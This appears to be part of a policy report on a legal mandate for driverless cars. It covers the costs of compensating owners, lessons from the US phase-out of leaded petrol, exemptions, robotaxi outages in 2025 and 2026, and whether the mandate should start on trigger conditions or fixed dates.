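|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | London's £2,000 for a scrapped car | People choose what suits them | May not cover any substitute |
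| Voucher | Cash for clunkers | The money must go on the substitute | No use to people who can't pay the rest |
| Equipment and installation | Britain's television scheme | Reaches people who can't shop for it or fit it | Costs more per person |
| Subsidised fares | London's bus and tram passes | People need no savings or credit | The cost returns every year |
| Retrofit | American converter boxes | Owners keep what they have | No driverless kit for ordinary cars exists |

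A $50 converter box let people keep a television that might have cost several hundred dollars to replace. A $5,000 kit that made an old car driverless would likewise let people keep their cars. Until someone sells one, a legislature has to choose another form of help, which for most poor households means help with fares. A $10,000 voucher towards a $30,000 self-driving car would still leave $20,000 to borrow. At 8% over six years, the payments would be about $4,200 a year, and running costs would bring the total to $7,200. A household with an income of $25,000 that now spends $3,800 a year on driving would have to spend another 14% of its income.

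Sellers may also keep part of any subsidy. If every eligible buyer gets $10,000 to spend on a self-driving car and few are available, prices will rise. A robotaxi company with no competitor could raise its fares if the state paid part of them. A state could avoid this by inviting companies to bid for a contract that fixes the fare.

### Universal or means-tested help

NTIA first planned to give coupons only to households that relied on an antenna. It had no list of them, and GAO had warned that checking eligibility would be difficult and slow. So NTIA let any household apply until it had committed $890 million, and then reserved $450 million for people who stated that they had no pay television. It didn't check applicants' incomes, because it thought that only a continuing programme such as food stamps could justify the administrative work.

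Universal help is simple, and the waste matters little when each coupon is worth $40. But at $10,000 a car, paying for all 280 million American vehicles would cost $2.8 trillion, and the rich would get the most. Based on average car ownership, a household in the poorest fifth would typically get $10,000, while one with a very high income would get $26,000. Limiting the payment to one car per household would remove most of that difference.

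Means tests often fail to reach the people they are meant to help. ArcaMax cites a study of Atlanta in which poorer households were less likely to benefit from electric-car incentives, because the incentives were credits against income tax that they might not owe. A California programme for low-income buyers also fell short because its application was complex and its deadlines were tight.

A state could avoid new application forms by paying everyone already enrolled in another benefit. About 22 million American households received food stamps in 2024, and $10,000 for each would cost $220 billion. Some of these households have no car, while many just above the income limit depend on one. With a sudden cut-off, a family earning a dollar over the limit would also lose the full $10,000, so the payment should shrink gradually as income rises.

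### What it would cost to help 56 million car owners

Suppose the government helped the owners of a fifth of the country's 280 million light vehicles. That is 56 million owners with one car each, and at $10,000 apiece the bill would be:

56 million × $10,000 = $560 billion

This is about 400 times the $1.4 billion that people redeemed in television coupons. There would be only 1.6 times as many payments, but each would be 250 times as large. The total is more than half of what the United States spends on defence in a year. Money alone would not be enough, because 56 million cars equal three and a half years of all new-car sales in the country.

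If the help took the form of fares, the government would pay each household's extra cost of travel, which is the fare per mile (p) times the miles (m), minus what it saves on its car (C). For N households, the yearly cost is:

N × (p × m − C)

The table uses 56 million households, 10,000 miles a year and $3,800 saved on the old car.

| Fare per mile | Subsidy per household per year | Cost per year | How long $10,000 would last |
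|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (Tesla's Austin price) | $13,200 | $739 billion | 9 months |
| $1.00 | $6,200 | $347 billion | 19 months |
| $0.50 | $1,200 | $67 billion | 8 years |
| $0.38 | Nothing | Nothing | Not needed |

At today's prices, subsidizing fares for a year would cost more than the one-off payment, but the cost would drop quickly as fares fell. Spread over ten years without interest, the $560 billion payment comes to $56 billion a year, or $1,000 per household. Fares would have to fall to 48 cents a mile for a subsidy to cost the same. A government that promised to cover the full difference would bear the risk of a price it doesn't control, while a single $10,000 payment would move that risk to the household.

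A legislature could spend less by subsidising fewer miles. Subsidising 3,000 miles a year at Tesla's price would cost $1,300 per household, or $73 billion in total. But a ten-mile commute alone takes about 5,000 miles a year, so many of these people could not get to work. The saving would come from poorer people travelling less.

A local mandate is much easier to afford. In a city with 300,000 cars, giving a fifth of the owners $10,000 each would cost $600 million. That is a lot for a city but possible with state or federal help. The program would also show how many people claim the aid before a larger government commits to offering it.

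### Who would pay

Suska's charge on rides looks affordable if software does all of the country's driving. At 1.75 cents a mile, it would raise the $56 billion a year, and someone who travelled 10,000 miles would pay $175 a year.

The money would arrive too late, however. Most of the payments would fall due when the ban began, but at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, the charge would bring in about $3.5 million a year, so the government would have to borrow against future rides. Former drivers would also pay the charge, and so repay part of their compensation with every trip. Uber's passengers chose a cheaper service and could fairly share the gain with taxi owners, but former drivers would have no choice about riding.

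A government could also collect from others who would save money from safer roads. NHTSA estimated that crashes cost the economy $340 billion in 2019, not counting the value of lost life and health. Taxpayers bore about $30 billion of that. If software prevented 82% of the taxpayers' share, governments would save about $25 billion a year, less than half of what the ten-year plan needs. Private insurers paid about half of the $340 billion, so their savings would be several times larger. A temporary levy on car insurers could collect some of those savings before competition lowered premiums.

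## Setting the dates and the exemptions

The cost of helping people switch depends heavily on the date a legislature picks, because fares and self-driving cars will probably get cheaper. But each year of waiting brings crashes that software might have prevented. Regulators faced a similar choice over lead in petrol. They had growing evidence that lead harmed children, but millions of cars ran on leaded petrol, and the United States took more than twenty years to remove it from road use.

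### How the United States phased out leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise its octane, which keeps fuel from burning too early in the engine. From the 1975 model year, carmakers fitted catalytic converters to clean other pollutants out of the exhaust. Lead ruins a converter, so owners of the new cars needed unleaded fuel, which few stations sold.

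The EPA therefore started with supply. From July 1974 petrol stations had to offer unleaded fuel, though small retailers were exempt (Newell and Rogers 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). Carmakers had to fit a filler neck too narrow for a leaded nozzle. Owners of older cars had to do nothing. A government could likewise begin by requiring companies to offer driverless service in more places before it restricts anyone.

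The agency also set out to reduce the lead in older cars' fuel. EPA (1973) announced a limit of 1.7 grams per gallon from July 1975, falling to 0.6 by July 1978. After a lawsuit and several postponements, the first limit took effect in October 1979.

| From | Lead limit (grams per gallon) | Petrol it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, or 0.8 in the first year for refiners that made more unleaded | Average of leaded and unleaded |
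| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | None allowed | All road fuel |

The 1982 limit was higher than the one before it, but it applied only to leaded petrol. The earlier limit was an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all petrol, so a refiner whose petrol was half unleaded could put a full gram in each leaded gallon. That allowance grew every year as new cars raised sales of unleaded, which is why the EPA changed the measure.

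Small refiners got more time because they often lacked the equipment to replace the lost octane. In 1979 the smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, more than five times the main limit, and about 60% of refineries qualified for some relief. The EPA narrowed the definition of a small refinery in 1982 and ended the special limits in July 1983.

Trading then replaced most of this special treatment. Under the limit of 1.1 grams, a refiner that made a million gallons with 0.9 grams each had 200,000 grams to spare, and could sell that allowance to a refiner whose older plant needed 1.3. In 1985 refiners could also save unused allowances and use them before the end of 1987. They saved 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA had predicted, and Newell and Rogers estimated the gain from saving allowances alone at over $225 million. By mid-1987 refiners were trading more than half of the allowances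 they used.

Carmakers could trade in a similar way under a mandate requiring a rising share of new cars to drive themselves, with those that exceeded the share selling credits to those that fell short. The lead programme shows how such trading can go wrong. Anyone who diluted leaded petrol with alcohol earned credits, so about 600 alcohol blenders, mostly large service stations, joined a scheme designed for some 250 refineries. Their reports were full of errors, and some traders sold credits for petrol that did not exist.

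### Why the limits got stricter

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead rules that was widely expected to weaken them, but the EPA tightened them instead. It did so partly because of new evidence of harm to children, and partly because several large refiners had already paid for the equipment to comply and did not want competitors excused. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, many refiners that had fought regulation since the 1920s came to oppose the White House's effort to relax it. A mandate introduced in stages could gain defenders in the same way, since a carmaker that had rebuilt its factories would want the rule to last.

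Lower costs and further health studies led to the much larger cut of 1985 and 1986. The EPA expected the new limit to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring $7.8 billion in benefits, mostly from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men. According to *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985), the agency also expected the limit to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986.

Drivers also undermined the rules. Leaded petrol cost about seven cents a gallon less, so some people used a funnel or widened the filler neck to put it in cars that needed unleaded. EPA inspections in the early 1980s found signs of this in more than one car in ten. A driver who bought 500 gallons a year saved only $35 and ruined an expensive catalytic converter. A motorist who could save several dollars a trip by driving by hand would have a much stronger reason to ignore an AI-only zone.

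Owners of older cars worried that gasoline without lead would damage their engines. Lead deposits cushioned the metal seats on which exhaust valves close, and without them the seats in some engines could wear away. EPA was still considering how much lead those engines needed when it announced the 0.1 limit. It had estimated that a full ban in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it delayed the ban to avoid damaging engines. By the time the ban took effect in 1996, almost all the lead was already gone from gasoline.

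Much of the decline in lead use would have happened anyway as people replaced their cars. Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refiners accounted for about 36% of the fall between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level it would otherwise have reached around 1987. The limits worked quickly because drivers buy fuel every week, so a change at the refinery soon reached even the oldest cars. A mandate for driverless cars has no similar way to improve the cars people already own, unless someone sells a kit that makes them driverless.

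When lead was removed from gasoline, refiners replaced about a third of the lost octane with additives such as MTBE, which, according to McGarity (2019), polluted groundwater that supplied cities across the country. The EPA had the power to prevent this but did not use it. A regulator overseeing a change from human drivers to software would also need to watch for new kinds of harm, such as a single fault that affects a whole fleet.

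When the UN's environment programme began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, more than 100 countries still used it. Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it in July 2021, 25 years after the American ban.

### How much proof a court required

Lead additive makers, including Ethyl Corporation and DuPont, challenged the 1973 limits in court. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". People also absorbed lead from food, water, paint and dust, so no study could isolate the harm from car exhaust.

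The companies won at first, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the limits in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The panel required evidence that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount was a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the limits by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger people is to put them at risk, so the EPA did not have to wait for proof of actual harm. Whether a risk justified a rule depended on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, and several inconclusive studies could together be enough evidence. The majority described regulators as "unequipped with crystal balls and unable to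 read the future". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the clause to cover additives that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

The ruling matters more if the legislature lets an agency decide when software is safe enough than if it bans human driving itself, because a legislature would not have to prove its case under rational-basis review. A statute that let officials act once automated cars "are safer" would invite the same dispute over how much proof they need. The drafters could avoid this by stating the standard of proof, as Congress did after *Ethyl*. A court might be less lenient now, since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Replacing lead also cost only about two cents a gallon, and a court would probably want firmer evidence before it let an agency impose something as costly as a driving ban.

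### Old cars and small aircraft

The European Union banned leaded petrol from 2000 but gave a few member states extra time. It still lets a country allow small amounts, sold through enthusiasts' groups, for "old vehicles of a characteristic nature". Lawmakers first capped these sales at 0.5% of all petrol, and later at 0.03%.

A cap like this could work for driving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a cap of 0.03% would allow almost a billion miles, enough for nearly a million collectors to drive 1,000 miles each. At the current rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, those miles would lead to about 11 deaths a year. The original cap of 0.5% would allow 16 billion miles and lead to about 176 deaths.

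The American exemption for aircraft has no such cap. The 1996 ban covered only road fuel, and most piston-engined aircraft still burn petrol with up to 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, 21 times the last limit for cars. These aircraft now produce most US lead emissions into the air. A lower-octane unleaded fuel suits about two-thirds of them, but the rest have high-performance engines that burn most of the fuel. A driving mandate could face the same problem, because the people hardest to serve by robotaxi include tradespeople and rural residents who drive the most.

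In 2022 Santa Clara County, California, stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports, which have homes nearby. Pilots objected that many aircraft could not safely use the unleaded alternative, and Congress responded with a rule in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act of 2024. An airport that sold leaded fuel in 2022 must keep selling it until the end of 2030. It may stop earlier only if it offers an unleaded fuel that meets an industry standard and has FAA approval for nearly all piston aircraft. A city that wanted to end human driving before the rest of the country could face similar resistance and a similar federal rule.

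The end of 2030 is also the national target for ending leaded aviation fuel, with 2032 for Alaska, where small aircraft are often the only transport. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA kept the 2030 goal in July but did not settle the detailed schedule for either phase. A few days earlier, the agency's deputy administrator had called the timetable aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). Many decisions still depend on testing and a second plan (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*). In November, the Government Accountability Office was asking Alaskan pilots about fuel supplies and costs (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*).

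### How long old cars would last

Suppose that from a certain date every new car can drive itself, and that owners scrap 5% of the remaining old cars each year. After t years, 0.95^t of the old cars would still be on the road. Half would remain after ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years, and a tenth, or 28 million cars, after about 45 years. At the slightly lower scrappage rate that S&P Global Mobility measured in 2025, it would take about 50 years to reach a tenth.

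This model is reasonable for the first few years but wrong in later ones. Owners scrap few new cars and many old ones, but the model assumes that a 30-year-old car is no more likely to be scrapped than a new one. Today's rate of about 5% is an average for a population of cars that new sales keep young, and it would rise once those sales stopped. At the other extreme, if every car lasted exactly 20 years and the country had equal numbers of every age, owners would still scrap 5% of today's total each year, but none of today's cars would remain after 20 years.

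| Years after the sales ban | Left if owners scrap 5% of the remainder each year | Left if every car lasts exactly 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 15 | 46% | 25% |
| 20 | 36% | None |
| 45 | 10% | None |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. Owners would keep old cars longer once they could not buy new ones, which is the Gruenspecht effect, and some would keep them almost indefinitely, especially collectors, who rarely scrap cars. Cubans still drive tens of thousands of American cars from the 1950s because imports stopped soon after the revolution and there was little to replace them.

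But old cars travel fewer miles. If the last tenth of cars were driven half as far as the others, human drivers would cover only about 5% of the miles. Those miles would still matter to safety, because the oldest cars are the least safe.

A use ban can set a date for taking the last human-driven cars off the road. If a state ended sales in 2035 and use in 2055, the use ban would affect about 36% of today's number of cars under one model and none under the other. Nationally, the range is zero to 100 million cars, so a legislature choosing both dates now would be guessing at the cost. It could instead start the use ban when only 5% of the original cars were left. At $10,000 each, paying for the last 14 million would cost $140 billion, a quarter of the $560 billion estimate for helping 56 million owners.

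### Exemptions from a driving mandate

Historic cars are the easiest exemption to defend, provided that the definition doesn't expand to cover newer cars. Many US states issue special plates to any car more than 25 years old. Under a rolling rule like that, a car sold in 2034, the year before a sales ban, would count as historic in 2059, and every surviving car would eventually qualify. California had this problem with its smog tests, which used to exempt cars once they turned 30. In 2004 its legislature replaced the rolling exemption with a fixed one for cars built before the 1976 model year. A driving mandate could use a fixed build date and an annual mileage limit, which an officer could check on the odometer.

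Rural roads need an exemption at first because they lack both robotaxi service and safety evidence. But so many crash deaths happen there that a permanent exemption would leave out much of the possible benefit. Remote areas could instead get a later deadline, as Alaska did for aviation fuel. The government would have to pay for service in those areas, or residents would have nothing to ride in when the deadline arrived. Rural residents would also need to drive to the edge of any AI-only town and change vehicles there.

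The Amish families' dispute over septic systems suggests that religious objectors may have a right to an exemption under a religious freedom law. Letting collectors drive would strengthen the objectors' claim. The simplest answer is to give both groups the same permit with the same mileage limit, so that officials don't have to judge anyone's reasons, but the limit would be too low for objectors who have to commute.

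Emergencies need two rules. Police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews and people repairing power lines would need permission to drive whenever their work required it. Private drivers would need a defence for cases such as rushing an injured child to hospital when no robotaxi is available. Most states already recognise a defence of necessity in criminal law, but few people would know whether it covered them, so the statute should name the common cases.

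Private land is the least controversial exemption, because a driver alone on a farm or a racetrack endangers few outsiders. But it is hard to decide what counts as private. Many gated communities own their roads, and children and visitors walk on them just as they do on public streets. A definition based on who has access would work better than one based on who owns the road. Farmers would also need to cross public roads between their fields.

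### When the software stops

The argument for keeping some human drivers is that software can fail in many cars at once, often when people most need to travel. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests caused a backlog that left some cars waiting in the road. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

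*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stoppages, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at a substation.

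If 1,000 cars produced 1,600 long stoppages, a city of 400,000 cars with the same software would have had 640,000. That is a worst case, because Waymo says it can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so the cars no longer need to request help at each dark traffic light. But more cars would get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, the law school's internet centre, noted in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote staff might need to move the cars in a particular order.

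Later failures had other causes. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. China then suspended new licences for automated vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

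On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars got stuck in holiday crowds in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed, and asked for proof that the cars could handle large incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

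Waymo also paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A week earlier, on 11 November, California's motor vehicle department had barred the company from the state's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This was the company's second halt on California's freeways in 2026, and California would have had to suspend any AI-only rule for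 those freeways both times.

Human drivers are an imperfect backup. When traffic signals went dark in December, ordinary traffic jammed too, and city officials told people to stay home. After years of a mandate, many people would be out of practice when an emergency came. Steering wheels in every car would also let passengers take over at the wrong moment and add cost to vehicles that could do without them. In ordinary years, the software would probably prevent far more deaths than an occasional outage would cause.

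An earthquake or a wildfire could be much worse than a power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads in such a disaster. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that robotaxis could not simply stay off the road during major events, because a hospital technician still has to get to work. Such workers can now drive themselves, but a mandate would remove that option.

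Other fields have kept old skills for this reason. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant autopilot use was weakening their skills. In 2015 the US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, about a decade after it had stopped, partly because satellite signals can fail. A government could keep a reserve of drivers. If 1% of the country's 240 million licensed drivers practised for one day a year, at $200 each, the annual cost would be about $480 million. They would also need vehicles with manual controls, such as ambulances, buses and some robotaxis. The statute would have to let officials suspend the ban immediately, and require companies to prove that a firefighter could move a disabled car.

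### Triggers instead of fixed dates

With a fixed date, manufacturers know when to be ready, but the legislature has to choose it before anyone knows what robotaxis will cost or where they will run. The legislature could instead write a trigger, a measurable condition that starts the mandate once met. Congress can lawfully do this, because in *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that took effect when the president found that another country was treating American goods unfairly.

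| Trigger | Possible test | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fares stay at or below 38 cents a mile for two years | Companies cut fares to start the mandate, then raise them |
| Coverage | 98% of trips in the district get a car within 15 minutes, including for wheelchair users | Companies leave once people have sold their cars |
| Safety | Injury crashes are at least 50% below the human rate on the same roads | An update makes the software worse after the test |
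| Outages | The fleet clears the streets within 30 minutes in a rehearsed power cut | The real emergency is harder than the rehearsal |
| Old cars | Only 5% of the original cars remain | Owners keep their cars and the test is never met |

A mandate should probably require several of these together. Safe software doesn't help people who can't afford the fare or who live where no car comes. Each district would need its own test, because a national average could be met while whole counties had no service. Most of the ways a trigger can fail happen after the mandate starts, so the conditions should continue to apply. If a company raised its fares above the limit or a regulator barred it from freeways, people could drive again until the problem was solved. That only works while they still have cars, which is a reason to delay any rule that makes people give them up.

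Triggers make planning harder for everyone else. The 1997 television law let stations keep their analog signal in areas where fewer than 85% of households could receive digital broadcasts. Nobody could predict when an area would reach that figure, and in 2005 Congress chose a firm date instead. A trigger also lets whoever controls the measurement hurry or block the change. A robotaxi company that expected a captive market would have a strong incentive to meet the test briefly, while a taxi drivers' union might try to keep the company out of the last few neighbourhoods.

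Fixed dates have a poor record too. The first lead limits came four years late, Congress postponed the end of analog television by four months at the last minute, and the light-bulb ban took effect more than three years after its statutory date. The FAA hoped to have a replacement for leaded aviation fuel by 2018. Dates usually slip when the substitute is not ready, or when so many people are unprepared that politicians worry. Each delay also favors those who waited over the companies that invested on time.

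Combining the two approaches would limit these problems. A legislature could set an earliest date that gave carmakers and households at least ten years' notice. After that date, the mandate would start in each district once the district met the conditions. The law would also need to say what happens if officials never check whether a district has met them. The Department of Energy avoided the light-bulb law's backstop by arguing that no Secretary had made the decision that would trigger it. Drafters could prevent that argument by tying the trigger to figures that companies must publish every quarter, and by letting any resident ask a court to enforce the mandate.
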